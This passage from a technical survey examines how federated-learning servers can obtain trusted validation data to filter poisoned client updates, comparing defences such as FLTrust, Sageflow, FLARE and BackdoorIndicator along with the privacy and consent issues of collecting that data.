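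If clients send their gradients uncompressed, the average squared length of ∇f over the training run is at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks with more rounds and the second with smaller steps, but neither change reduces the third, 2η₀/(1 − η₁). This term is 4η₀ when η₁ = 0.5 and 20η₀ when η₁ = 0.9. The result doesn't require convexity, so it's more relevant to neural networks, but an operator can't measure η₀ or η₁ without access to the clients' data.

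### Covering every class

Random sampling easily misses rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of client data, the chance that 100 random examples contain none of it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With twenty such classes, about seven will be missing on average. A 95% chance of including at least one example of a 1% class requires 299 examples, and one example is too few to evaluate a client reliably.

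A class missing from the trusted set biases the server against clients who mostly hold that class. When a classifier trains on an example, it raises its output for the correct class and lowers its outputs for all the others. If the trusted set has no pictures of bicycles, every example in it lowers the output for "bicycle". An honest client who photographs mostly bicycles then sends an update that conflicts with g₀ on the parameters behind that output, and the client's score falls.

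Shestakov and colleagues tested size and coverage separately. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten clients, six of which had flipped their labels, for 100 rounds:

| Trusted set | Best accuracy in any round | Accuracy in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 0.844 | 0.683 |
| 500 images | 0.841 | 0.674 |
| 1,000 images | 0.839 | 0.622 |
| 1,500 images | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| 2,000 images | 0.838 | 0.838 |
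| 1,500 images in greyscale | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 1,500 images, strongly altered | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| 1,500 images, 5 of 10 classes | 0.828 | 0.636 |
| 1,500 images, 2 of 10 classes | 0.160 | 0.102 |

Training failed when eight classes were missing from the trusted images, but removing the images' colour made little difference. The size of the trusted set didn't affect the best accuracy reached in any round, but an operator needs reliable test data to identify that round. Last-round accuracy was better with sets of 1,500 or more images. The paper gives only one figure for each table row, so some of the drops in accuracy late in training may be due to chance.

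The same paper's run of FLTrust shows that a number from one set-up may not hold in another. Without an attack, FLTrust reached an accuracy of 0.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.82 in Cao and colleagues' own tests, and three of the five attacks reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. Shestakov and colleagues used a different network, fewer clients and a larger share of attackers, so the two results don't contradict each other.

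The scoring rule also affects how much data the server needs. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 trusted examples by default. It describes this as consistent with FLTrust, although it is thirty times FLTrust's default. When a client's update disagrees with the server's, the method mixes some of the server's update into it instead of discarding it. At the usual setting, an update at right angles to the server's becomes half server update. Errors in the trusted set therefore enter the model directly, and accuracy fell as the set was reduced from 6,000 examples to 2,000. Cao and colleagues saw a similar danger when they averaged the server's update, g₀, with the clients' updates at full weight. The error rate under the adaptive attack rose from 0.06 to 0.94.

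Xiao and colleagues draw equal numbers of examples from every class, which guarantees coverage better than a larger random sample would. Equal numbers distort the class proportions, so a server that measures accuracy should weight each class by its estimated share of client data. When they removed three classes from the set, accuracy fell but stayed above that of FLTrust with a complete set.

A validation set can include every class and still have gaps. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), the clients hold handwritten letters, and many classes contain both the capital and the small form. The server's synthetic examples show only one form of each letter, so they cover every class but miss many of the shapes that clients write. A keyboard has no short list of classes, so its operator would have to list groups instead, such as languages, dialects, kinds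 of app and message lengths, and set a minimum number of examples for each.

### Label accuracy and refreshing

Small sets need very accurate labels. With 100 examples spread evenly over ten classes, one wrong label affects a tenth of the evidence for its class. At this size, it takes little work for two people to label every example independently and a third to settle disagreements. Doing the same for 3,000 examples takes considerable work, but each mistake matters less. Next-word prediction needs no labellers, since the next word is the label, but someone still has to check that the text is what a person would really type.

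No experiment described here measures how often an operator should replace the set. Cao and colleagues used the same 100 examples for up to 2,500 rounds, on client data that never changed. Real users adopt new slang and photograph new products, and each change widens the mismatch between their data and the set. The model may also fit the trusted examples almost perfectly, and g₀ then reflects little more than the peculiarities of those examples. That could be one reason the smaller sets in Shestakov and colleagues' experiment did worse in late rounds, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

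Xiao and colleagues recommend auditing and replacing the validation data periodically but don't say how often. An operator could reasonably do this in response to events it can observe, such as the launch of a new language or image category. It could also set a maximum age for text, which goes out of date faster than photographs of animals.

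## Collecting examples from employees and consenting users

Once an operator has listed the groups its trusted set must cover, it can ask its own employees for examples, pay annotators to produce them, or invite users to share some of theirs. A server that scores updates by direction may need only a few hundred examples, so the operator needs varied contributors but not many of them. It also takes on duties to each contributor.

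### Employees, annotators and users

Employees are the quickest to reach. The company knows who they are, can install a special version of the app on their phones and can go back to them with questions. Their examples are more realistic when they use the app for everyday tasks, such as texting family, than when they type nonsense to test a keyboard. But a technology company's staff are mostly working-age adults with recent phones, and they share a lot of vocabulary that other people never use.

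Paid annotators can supply examples that employees and consenting users don't. The company can order forty Tamil messages about travel or thirty photographs of bicycles at night, and the annotators don't have to reveal anything about their own lives. At three minutes per example, annotators need 50 hours to produce 1,000 examples. But people probably don't write invented messages the way they write real ones. This matters less for photographs, because a bicycle looks much the same whether or not the photographer was paid.

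Opted-in users, such as those who supplied Google's Gboard snippets, give the most realistic examples because they belong to the population that the server will be scoring. The company has to build a consent screen, an upload path and a way to delete data, but after that each example costs almost nothing. Avent, Korolova and colleagues (2017) point out in *BLENDER* that many companies already have beta testers who accept less privacy than ordinary users. Pre-release versions of Firefox, for instance, automatically send usage data to Mozilla. Beta testers are easy to recruit, but people who install unfinished software aren't typical users. The company also has the least control over opted-in users. It can't easily tell whether their examples are genuine, and attackers can opt in too.

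### From consent to deletion

Whoever the contributors are, the operator has to go through much the same steps:

1. Choose contributors. Invite people at random within each group on the list, and limit how many examples any one person can supply.
2. Ask for consent to a stated use. "We will use these sentences for twelve months to check other phones' contributions to the keyboard model" is specific. "To improve our services" is not.
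3. Collect the examples. Show contributors each one before it leaves the phone, and let them remove any they would rather keep private.
4. Strip identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers.
5. Label the examples, with a second person checking each label.
6. Limit retention. Restrict access, and set a deletion date when collection starts.
7. Handle withdrawal. Delete the person's examples and replace them from a reserve for the same group.

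Stripping identifiers such as names can make the validation set less realistic, because people type names all the time. Replacing each name with an invented one of the same kind preserves the structure of the sentence.

When a contributor withdraws, the operator has to find that person's examples, so it must keep a link between people and examples, such as a random code whose key it stores elsewhere. It also needs a reserve of examples to replace the ones it deletes. If a class has ten examples and one contributor supplied four of them, that person's withdrawal removes 40% of the class's examples. The server can leave the deleted examples out of later rounds, but it can't easily undo their influence on the scores it has already given or on the model produced by the earlier rounds.

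Data protection law supports most of these steps. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. A company must state its purpose when it collects personal data, and it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. An operator that already holds text from users who opted in therefore has to check whether they agreed to its use for validation or only for another purpose, such as training.

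The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, considers it unlikely that employees freely consent to their employer using their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. A company can reduce this pressure by hiding employees' choices from their managers, but it may still need a legal basis other than consent.

Messages and photographs also contain information about other people. A volunteer who shares her half of a conversation can't consent on behalf of a friend whose illness she mentions. Removing the friend's name may not be enough, since someone who knows the volunteer could still guess who the friend is.

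### What contributors give up

Contributors give up federated learning's protection for the examples they share, while everyone else keeps it and benefits from the filter. The difference is greatest where secure aggregation hides the other users' updates. Where the server receives plain updates, ordinary users are less well protected than they may think; Suliman and Leith were able to recover typed words from such updates.

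The privacy risk continues after collection. The trusted examples affect the scores in every round, and therefore the global model that the server sends to everyone. A differential privacy guarantee that covers the clients' training data doesn't automatically cover the trusted examples.

Contributors can also get a formal privacy guarantee. Avent and colleagues propose a hybrid model of differential privacy, in which all users get the same privacy parameter ε but differ in whom they trust. Opted-in users send their raw data to the company, which adds noise before releasing any result. All other users add randomness on their own devices, so the company never sees their true data. This second arrangement, called local differential privacy, usually needs far more users to reach the same accuracy.

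The BLENDER algorithm applies the hybrid model to finding the most popular web searches and the links people click. It builds a short, noisy list of popular records from the opted-in users' data. Each other user's device then reports which record on the list is that user's, but with a known probability it reports a random one instead. The server corrects for this randomness and combines the two groups' estimates, giving more weight to the one with less variance. On search logs from about 520,000 AOL users, roughly 5% had to opt in before the ranking score passed 95%. On a log of about 5 million Yandex users, 1% was enough for all but the longest list.

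BLENDER collects statistics and does not train or defend a model. A trusted set could still divide the work the same way, with volunteers supplying the examples and other users helping to estimate how common each kind is.

Differential privacy reduces relative accuracy most for the classes with the fewest examples. Suppose an operator wants to publish how many examples of each class its volunteers supplied, so that outsiders can check the coverage. The operator adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to each count. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity, meaning the most that one person can change the counts, divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 1.4 when ε and the sensitivity are both 1. That is 14% of the count for a class with 10 examples and 0.014% for a class with 10,000.

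A sensitivity of 1 is correct only if each volunteer supplies a single example. If each can supply five, the sensitivity rises to 5 and the standard deviation to 7.1, which makes the count for a class with 10 examples almost useless. Avent and colleagues use a scale of 2/ε even with one record per person, because they protect against a change in someone's record, which lowers one count and raises another. The noise protects only the counts the operator publishes, and the examples are still readable on its server.

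### How much a little data helped in experiments

Researchers have tested small central datasets mainly to make federated models more accurate. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among ten clients so that each client had images of only one class. Plain averaging reached about 44% accuracy. They then gave every client a copy of a shared set covering all ten classes. With 4,000 shared images, equal to 10% of the clients' data, accuracy rose to 74.12%.

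The 5% figure for the shared set in the paper's abstract describes a version in which the server still has to hold the full 10%, or 4,000 images. The server first trains the model on all of them and then sends each client a random half, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues took the shared images in this experiment from a part of CIFAR-10 that they had kept separate from the clients' data, which is why they call the set not privacy-sensitive. Because no client contributed images, the experiment shows how useful a small balanced set can be, but not where to get one. *FedFMC* (2020) objects that legal and social barriers often prevent anyone from sharing data that represents all devices, and that this approach may increase unfairness between devices and the risk of poisoning.

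Copying the set to clients would also be a bad idea when it comes from volunteers or is used to score updates. Volunteers who agreed to share examples with a company didn't agree to share them with every other user. A malicious client with a copy could estimate the server's own update, g₀, and shape its own update to agree with g₀.

*Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (Yoshida, Nishio and colleagues, 2019) simulated 1,000 phones with 100 to 1,000 images each and let ten phones upload their images to the server. The server trained a model on the uploads and averaged it with the models from the other phones. When a typical phone had images from about two of the ten classes, accuracy was 13.5% higher on CIFAR-10 and 12.5% higher on Fashion-MNIST than with an earlier scheme that had no uploads. When a typical phone had about four classes, the gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 0.707 to 0.750. On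 CIFAR-10, training on the uploads alone did worse than any of the federated methods.

This design also aims for accuracy, and its simulation includes no attacks. The server trains on the uploads, so malicious ones would affect the model directly. The other phones don't keep all their data private either, because they report how many images of each class they hold before the server chooses which phones take part.

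Yoshida and colleagues assume that money or a free subscription would persuade some people to upload data. They add that if enough people did, the operator could train on the uploads and wouldn't need federated learning.

### When volunteers differ from other users

The ten phones that uploaded data in Hybrid-FL were a random sample of the thousand, but real volunteers choose themselves. They may write in the main language of the consent screen, own newer phones, or use the app more than most people do. Avent and colleagues acknowledge that BLENDER's estimates may be less accurate if opted-in users search for different things than other users, although the privacy guarantee still holds. A later paper, *The Power of The Hybrid Model for Mean Estimation* (2018), points out that BLENDER assumed the two groups had the same distribution.

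Simulations can hide this bias. One version of Hybrid-FL collected images from the phones with the fastest connections, and it did about as well as a version that balanced the classes. Yoshida and colleagues explain that connection speeds were random in their simulation, so choosing the fastest phones amounted to choosing phones at random. In a real city, connection speed depends partly on where people live and what they can afford.

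Quotas correct for differences between volunteers and clients that the operator can observe. Suppose 20% of clients write in Spanish but only 5% of volunteers do. If the operator accepts the first 100 examples, about five will be in Spanish. With a quota, it keeps recruiting until it has 20, which may mean paying Spanish-speaking annotators.

Reweighting takes less work because it uses the examples the operator already has. Each example gets a weight equal to its group's share of clients divided by the group's share of the set. The Spanish examples get 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the others get 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. This corrects the proportions but makes estimates less precise. By a standard measure of effective size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 68 examples in the right proportions. A single mistake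 in a Spanish example also now affects 4% of the total weight. Reweighting cannot help if the set has no Spanish examples.

Both methods require the operator to know the clients' true proportions. The operator's ordinary records may show language settings and phone models, but not what people write about or photograph. The survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) notes that even a balanced shared set is hard to obtain, because a server has no information about how data is distributed among its clients.

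The operator could estimate the proportions with a simplified form of BLENDER's reports. Suppose there are k groups. Each phone reports its true group with probability t = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), and otherwise picks one of the other groups at random, so that it picks any particular wrong group with probability q = (1 − t)/(k − 1). If a fraction r of the reports name a certain group, the estimate of its true share is

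p = (r − q) / (t − q)

With ten groups and ε = 1, t is about 0.23 and q about 0.085. A group with a true share of 5% should then appear in about 9.3% of reports, which the formula converts back to 5%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points with 10,000 phones and 0.2 points with a million, so the method could work for a large company but probably not for a small one. False reports also affect the estimate more than true ones. If 0.1% of phones always named the same group, they would raise its estimated share by about 0.6 points, because the correction multiplies the effect of every report, including theirs.

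The operator can match volunteers to clients by language, phone and age and still have too few examples of the messages that people most want to keep private. People who write about illness, debt or an affair have the most reason to refuse, and those who do volunteer may remove such messages before uploading. Protecting these messages is also a large part of the reason for using federated learning on a keyboard. Annotators could write substitutes, but they would have to guess what the real messages look like.

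### Taking a sample from every client

An operator can collect a few examples from every client instead of relying on volunteers. Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues do this in DiverseFL, a system described in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020). Before training starts, each client sends a small sample with the same mix of labels as its own data to a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server. In every round, software in the TEE trains the global model on each client's sample to get a guiding update for that client. The client's real update passes if it points in the same general direction as the guiding update (a cosine above zero) and is between half and twice as long. The TEE averages the updates that pass.

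A sample from each client gives the server a separate trusted set for each one, so a client with unusual data doesn't have to resemble the others. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 23 clients had about 2,170 images each, sorted so that most clients held only one class. Each contributed 1% or 3% of its images (roughly 22 or 65). With 3% samples and 5 clients sending random noise, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy, against 81.0% for a server given the list of clients to ignore. FLTrust did much worse, even though its trusted set was a random 1% of the training data. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the large differences between each client's data and that shared set.

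When 17 of the 23 clients were faulty, DiverseFL reached only 28.5% accuracy, the same as a server given the identities of the faulty clients. DiverseFL had filtered out the faulty clients, but the six that remained held about a quarter of the images and only a few of the ten classes.

DiverseFL defends against malfunctions, not attackers. Prakash and colleagues assume that clients are honest and supply clean samples, but that their hardware or software may go wrong later. They have in mind accredited hospitals, which have signed agreements and have reputations to protect. A malicious client could label purple cars as birds in both its sample and its training data. Its backdoored update would then match its guiding update, and the server would accept it.

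The computing load looks manageable. With 3% samples, one TEE could keep up with 38 to 105 clients, depending on the task, so a cohort of 1,000 phones would need between 10 and 27 TEEs. Current phones are faster than the Raspberry Pi 3 computers used as test clients, however, so they would leave each TEE less time. The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. Examples from every user leave the phone, and only the TEE hardware protects them. The paper does not consider that hardware's physical side channels, such as power consumption. An operator willing to accept this might prefer Google's newer design, which does all the training in the TEE.

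Clients could also share a summary of their examples. In *TriGuard-FL*, each client computes the mean and covariance of its examples' embeddings (the model's internal representations of them), adds noise, and sends the result to the server. The server averages these summaries into a common reference. Each client then drops examples that lie far from the reference and calculates a trust score from the distance between its own summary and the reference. This is meant to defend against poisoned training data, but the scoring runs on the clients, so a client with modified software could report any score.

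The paper also warns that small datasets often carry a greater risk of re-identification than large ones, because each record stands out more. The mean of a single example is that example's embedding, so only the added noise protects it. Volunteers face this risk too. The only Welsh speaker among a hundred contributors is easy to identify, and using quotas to make the set fair means deliberately recruiting people like her.

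### Trusting a few clients instead of holding their data

If the operator knows that certain clients are honest, it can leave their data where it is and use their updates as the reference. *H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in its defence and allows for a server that knows "even just one" honest client. The server averages the trusted clients' updates, weighted by how much data each client has, and compares the other clients' updates with that average.

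To save time, H+ compares only 50 randomly chosen parameters. For each one, if the reference value is x and the client's value is y, the similarity is

|x| / (|y − x| + |x|)

H+ averages these values, subtracts a penalty based on the update's length and keeps the best-scoring clients. It repeats this three times with different parameters and uses only the updates that qualify every time. The similarity measures closeness more than direction. If the reference value x is 2, a client that sends 2 gets a similarity of 1, one that sends −2 gets 1/3, and one that sends 10 gets only 0.2, even though 10 has the same sign as x.

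In tests with 50 clients on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, H+ did well even when 90% of the clients were malicious. Its best accuracy in any round was between 41% and 43% under four attacks, compared with 25% to 30% for FLTrust. It was less reliable when the clients' data differed more. On CIFAR-10, again with 90% malicious clients, H+ reached only 12.89% under one attack, while FLTrust reached 40.36%. Zuo and colleagues label these results "clean data" without specifying whether the reference data came from the server or from trusted clients, so the results are weak evidence for relying on trusted clients. The server also used the number of malicious clients to decide how many updates to keep. In a Tiny-ImageNet test with 30 of the 50 clients malicious, keeping 15 or 25 updates instead of the correct 20 lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points, and in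 some cases keeping 25 raised it.

Relying on a single trusted client is risky when data is non-IID. In the earlier FLTrust example, clients 1 and 2 were both honest and sent (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6). These updates are at right angles, so if the server had used client 1 as its reference, FLTrust's rule would have given client 2 a score of zero. A reference from many varied clients is safer, but the operator has to find enough of them that it can trust. Those are likely to be its employees, who have the same narrow range of languages, phones and habits described earlier.

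Using trusted clients' updates exposes less private information than collecting examples. The server needs only the average of these updates, so secure aggregation could hide the individual ones. The remaining clients would get less protection, because the server has to see each of their updates separately to score it.

This is harder to run on phones, because the trusted ones must take part in every round and a phone normally joins only while it is charging and on wi-fi. A company could keep a rack of its own phones plugged in, but nobody would write everyday messages on them, so it would have to load them with examples from somewhere else. It is easier for a group of hospitals, which can name two or three members whose systems it has audited and who can stay connected throughout training.

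## Using public data or data the provider already holds

An operator may be able to get validation data without recruiting anyone. Most providers train a first version of a model on their own servers before sending it to phones, and they often still have that data. Public datasets offer many more possible examples. Neither source requires new data from the clients. But nobody chose these examples to resemble the clients' data, so the operator has to check how similar they are and use them only for validation that doesn't require a closer match.

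### Preparing a candidate dataset

The operator starts by listing every dataset that covers at least part of the client task, along with each one's source and terms of use. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a tutorial on attacking and defending a federated sketch classifier, uses drawings from Quick, Draw!, which Google collected through an online game. The collection's CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone reuse the drawings with attribution.

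A licence like this settles copyright but not privacy. It doesn't show that a person whose face or message appears in a dataset agreed to this use, and the GDPR covers personal data even when the data is public. The GDPR's purpose limitation applies to data the operator collected itself, just as it does to volunteers' examples. Attackers can also plant examples in data taken from the web, so its provenance matters too.

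Next, the operator maps the dataset's labels to those of the client task. If the dataset distinguishes beagles from poodles and the task only has "dog", both become "dog". Splitting a label is harder. If the dataset has only "dog" and the task has both breeds, the server can add up the model's probabilities for the two. For a photo to which the model assigns 50% for beagle and 30% for poodle, the loss is −ln(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.22. The photo can still help to show whether a client's model recognises dogs. But a model that swaps the two breeds would assign 30% and 50% and have the same loss, so the server can't detect an attacker who swaps them. To detect the swap, the operator would need annotators to label the breeds.

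The trusted data also has to be in the same format as the clients' data. Participants in the tutorial's live session draw in black on a white canvas, while the Quick, Draw! images have white strokes on black, so the software inverts and shrinks each drawing before passing it to the model. A server that skipped such a step for its trusted set would judge clients on images unlike any they had trained on. For text, the server has to split words into tokens exactly as the phones do.

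### Measuring closeness without collecting client data

Phones can report simple statistics about their data, using the randomised reports described earlier for estimating group sizes. Suppose 50% of the messages on phones have fewer than five words, 30% have five to ten and 20% are longer, while the figures for a public collection are 10%, 20% and 70%. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences:

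½ (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5

Half of the public examples would have to move to another length category for the proportions to match. If the collection is large, the operator can draw fewer long messages from it. The content can still differ when the proportions match, because a five-word headline is as short as a five-word text to a friend.

A second method is to send a model to the phones, have each one test it on local examples, and collect only the totals. The operator then compares the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy on the candidate set. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's simulation, the starting model was right on 97.66% of an evaluation set drawn from the provider's data but on only 90.34% of the clients' training data, because they had deliberately given the clients drawings that were difficult for the model. A gap like this is a warning that the candidate set may not match the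 clients' data, but similar accuracies don't prove a match, because two quite different datasets can be equally hard.

For a server that scores updates by direction, the most relevant comparison is between updates. The operator can run a round with several hundred phones from one language group, use secure aggregation to obtain only their average update, and calculate its cosine with the server's own update, g₀. If the French group's average has a cosine of 0.6 and the Finnish group's has 0.1, the server's validation set probably represents Finnish badly. The comparison assumes that most of the phones are honest and that each update's length is capped, since a single huge update could dominate the average. Repeating it with different phones would help show whether a low cosine was due to chance.

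If the validation set closely matches the clients' data, the operator can use it to determine how much weight each client gets. With a looser match, it is safer to use the set only to reject extreme cases, or as common inputs for comparing clients.

### Keeping data from the provider's own training

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested the most convenient case. They took a small image model pretrained on photographs and trained it centrally on 40,000 sketches in ten classes, including circles, stars and T-shirts. They then trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, for 50 rounds across ten simulated clients. Each client had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, in uneven proportions.

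The server kept 1,000 sketches (100 per class) from the provider's first-stage data as its trusted set. It used FLTrust to score clients. In one attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the other, they added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training images and labelled those "donut", so that the pattern would become a backdoor trigger. The table shows how often the final model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

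| Attack | Malicious clients | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled circles | 3 of 10 | 12.60% | 0.80% |
| Relabelled circles | 5 of 10 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Relabelled circles | 10 of 10 | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 21.87% | 1.76% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 31.27% | 4.02% |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | 54.71% | 50.20% |

The five clients relabelling circles produced an odd result because they happened to hold only 21% of the circles, while the three malicious clients in the row above held 64%. The number of attackers mattered less than how much of the class they controlled. FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean sketches, and it made a full 50-round simulation, including the clients' training, take about 6% longer.

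FLTrust never gave any client a score of zero. In the backdoor test with five attackers, honest clients scored 0.43 on average and malicious ones 0.16, which correspond to angles of roughly 65 and 81 degrees from g₀. These scores reduced the attackers' combined weight from 50.1% to 26.6%. Rescaling every update to the same length probably provided much of the remaining protection, because the backdoor's success rate fell by far more than the attackers' weight. That rate was still rising slowly when training stopped, from 3.00% at round 40 to 4.02% at round 50, so it might have ended higher in a longer run.

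Even the honest scores are low for such a favourable set-up. One possible reason is that the clients' drawings were harder than the server's. Another is that the model had already trained on about four in five of the server's sketches, so it had little left to learn from them. An operator could easily avoid the second problem by setting the trusted examples aside before the first stage of training.

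Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, and their attackers did not try to evade FLTrust. They also acknowledge that the trusted set came from the same distribution as the images used to measure success, which favours the defence. The experiment is good evidence that retained data can work when a provider uses federated learning for a task it has already trained a model on centrally. It doesn't show what happens when the clients' data has come to differ from the provider's, and that difference is often why a provider wants to train on phones.

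### Public data for the same task

In *Sageflow*, Park, Han and colleagues (2021) designed a defence that uses public data held by the server. They argue that data centres typically have some, such as anonymised medical records released for research. Their method, which also copes with slow devices, runs every client's model on the public examples and makes two checks.

The first check measures how undecided the model is. If client i's model gives class q a probability P_q(x) on example x, its entropy over n public examples is

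Eᵢ = −(1/n) Σₓ Σ_q P_q(x) ln P_q(x)

With ten classes, a model that gives each class a probability of 10% has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. A model that gives 90% to one class and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.54. In most of the experiments, the server discarded any model with an entropy above 1.

The second check uses the loss Lᵢ on the public examples. The server weights each remaining model in proportion to nᵢ / Lᵢ^δ, where nᵢ is the client's number of training examples and δ controls how strongly a high loss reduces the weight.

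Each check catches attacks that the other misses. An attacker might send the global model multiplied by −0.1, which makes the weights so small that the predictions are close to uniform, with an entropy and a loss both near 2.3. An honest client with only two of the ten classes may have a higher loss than that, because its model confidently mislabels the other eight. A loss check alone could therefore rank the attacker's model above the honest one, but the high entropy reveals the attack. A client that trains on false labels sends a confident model with a high loss, which only the loss check catches.

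In tests on Fashion-MNIST, each of 100 devices held two classes and a fifth of the participants were malicious. Under the −0.1 attack, Sageflow reached 86.65% accuracy, against 33.70% for plain averaging and 68.01% for RFA, a rule based on the geometric median that needs no server data. Sageflow's advantage depended on the attack. When attackers flipped labels on CIFAR-10, RFA did slightly better (65.02% against 64.46%). Sageflow also stopped backdoors that relied on scaled-up updates but only slowed down unscaled ones, which do little harm to accuracy on ordinary images.

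The "public" data in these main experiments was a random 2% of the training set that also supplied the clients' data. In a test of different set sizes, the devices sent the server a share of their data. About 600 Fashion-MNIST images were enough in that test, but 18 were too few. Park and colleagues therefore show that the two checks work with well-matched data, but they don't show that public data is well matched.

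*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a later benchmark, used a real substitute, giving both Sageflow and FLTrust a trusted set from SVHN (photographed house numbers) while the clients held other images. When malicious clients swapped pairs of labels, Sageflow's accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points below that of attack-free training on MNIST, and 1.3 to 2.4 points below on USPS (digits from US mail). Under another attack, the gaps reached 9.5 points on MNIST and 21.1 on USPS. The benchmark gives no Sageflow scores for CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. SVHN's labels are digits, which don't correspond to classes such as animals or clothes, so a loss calculated from them would be meaningless.

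These results suggest that colour photographs of digits can replace handwritten ones as validation data, at least against mild attacks. Separating the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the attack's strength would require the same test with a well-matched set.

Under Sageflow's formulas, a poor match would also harm honest clients. If a client's loss is twice that of the others because the public set lacks data like its own, it gets half their weight when δ is 1. In the backdoor experiments δ was 5, which would reduce its weight to 1/32 of theirs. Honest clients' models may also make uncertain predictions on unfamiliar pictures and exceed the entropy limit. When Park and colleagues lowered that limit to 0.3, accuracy was poor because the server discarded too many devices. A mismatched public set could have a similar effect at the usual limit.

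### Comparing clients on the same few inputs

The server needs less from its examples if it uses them only to compare clients. *FLARE*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, first presented in 2022, compares the internal representations of the clients' models. The second-to-last layer of a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers, often 128 of them, which the last layer uses to choose a class. Wang and colleagues observed that a poisoned model can have parameters very close to those of honest models and still represent the same image quite differently.

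In every round, the server does the following:

1. It runs each client's model on the same small set of examples and records the representations.
2. For each pair of clients, it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is near zero when two groups of vectors look like samples from one distribution.
3. Each client "votes" for the half of the clients whose representations are nearest to its own.
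4. A client with c votes gets a weight proportional to eᶜ.

FLARE never compares a prediction with a correct answer, so these examples don't need labels for scoring, although the server does train the initial model on them. In the main experiments, the server had ten images, all from one class. With one attacker among ten clients, FLARE reduced the success rate of backdoors triggered by natural features of an image, such as stripes on clothing, to 0% in all six tests. With FLTrust, the success rate ranged from 0% to 40%. Under attacks meant to damage the model generally, with three attackers, the two methods did about equally well on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On images of cancer tissue, FLARE reached 76.4% and 77.5% accuracy, while FLTrust fell to about 11%.

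FLARE still needs an honest majority, because colluding attackers could otherwise vote for one another. In practice, detection became difficult once more than 30% of clients were malicious. Honest clients with unusual data can also lose influence if they receive few votes. Weight grows exponentially with votes, so a client with two votes gets only about a twentieth of the weight of one with five, since e³ is about 20. In tests with unevenly divided data, FLARE still kept backdoor success at 5% or less, but each client held at least eight of the ten classes.

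Comparing every pair of clients also takes time. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, it took 3.2 seconds for 10 clients and 28.3 seconds for 50. If part of that time grows with the number of clients and the rest with its square, 1,000 clients would take nearly two hours per round on that machine. A large operator could use more hardware or compare clients in groups, but the method suits a small group of hospitals better than a large number of phones.

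Wang and colleagues suggest getting the examples from a trusted client. Public images seem a reasonable alternative, since the server needs only inputs on which honest models behave alike. The experiments don't test public images, though, and honest models may well behave differently on images that none of them has been trained to recognise.

*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses public data before federated training starts. The server trains on this data, records the resulting updates, and teaches a second network to compress and reconstruct them. A client's update is suspicious if this network reconstructs it badly. The public data therefore has to produce updates like those of honest clients. This is hard when data is non-IID, because a client with two classes may send updates that central training on all ten would never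 produce. Wang and colleagues don't include this detector in their comparison, but they argue that defences based on parameters alone have limited effect against recent attacks, which can make a malicious update as close to the honest ones as these are to each other.

### Unrelated data as a probe for backdoors

Tests on ordinary examples can miss a backdoor, so *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) tests models on out-of-distribution examples, which don't belong to the client task. If the clients classify animals, the server might use pictures of furniture.

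The defence relies on an observation about how backdoors interact. If someone plants one backdoor in a model and then a second with the same target label, training the second helps to keep the first alive. The server makes use of this by planting a harmless one of its own:

1. It gives the unrelated pictures labels from the real task, for example "cat" for a chair, and trains the global model until it has learned them.
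2. It sends this model to the clients, who train it as usual.
3. It tests each returned model on the unrelated pictures.

An honest client trains only on ordinary animal pictures, and the model tends to forget the false label "cat" that the server taught it for a chair. A malicious client trains the model to answer "cat" whenever a picture contains its trigger. Like the chair, pictures with a trigger are out of distribution, so this training reinforces the link between unusual inputs and "cat", and the model still calls the chair a cat. The server rejects a returned model if it still gives too many of the server's pictures their false labels.

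The pictures don't have to resemble client data because the server only checks whether a client's training preserved an artificial response, not whether the client learned the task correctly. The server also doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label in advance. If its pictures carry labels from across the task, some of them can share the attacker's target label.

The method gives no evidence about attacks that only make the model worse, so it can't replace a realistic trusted set. The server also has to change the model that every client receives without harming its normal performance. An honest client that takes very few training steps might not erase what the server trained into the model. Models also tend to favour certain labels when given unfamiliar inputs, so an honest client's model could label a chair as a cat even if it has no backdoor. An operator would have to measure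 how often this happens with honest clients before rejecting anyone.

### Where public data falls short

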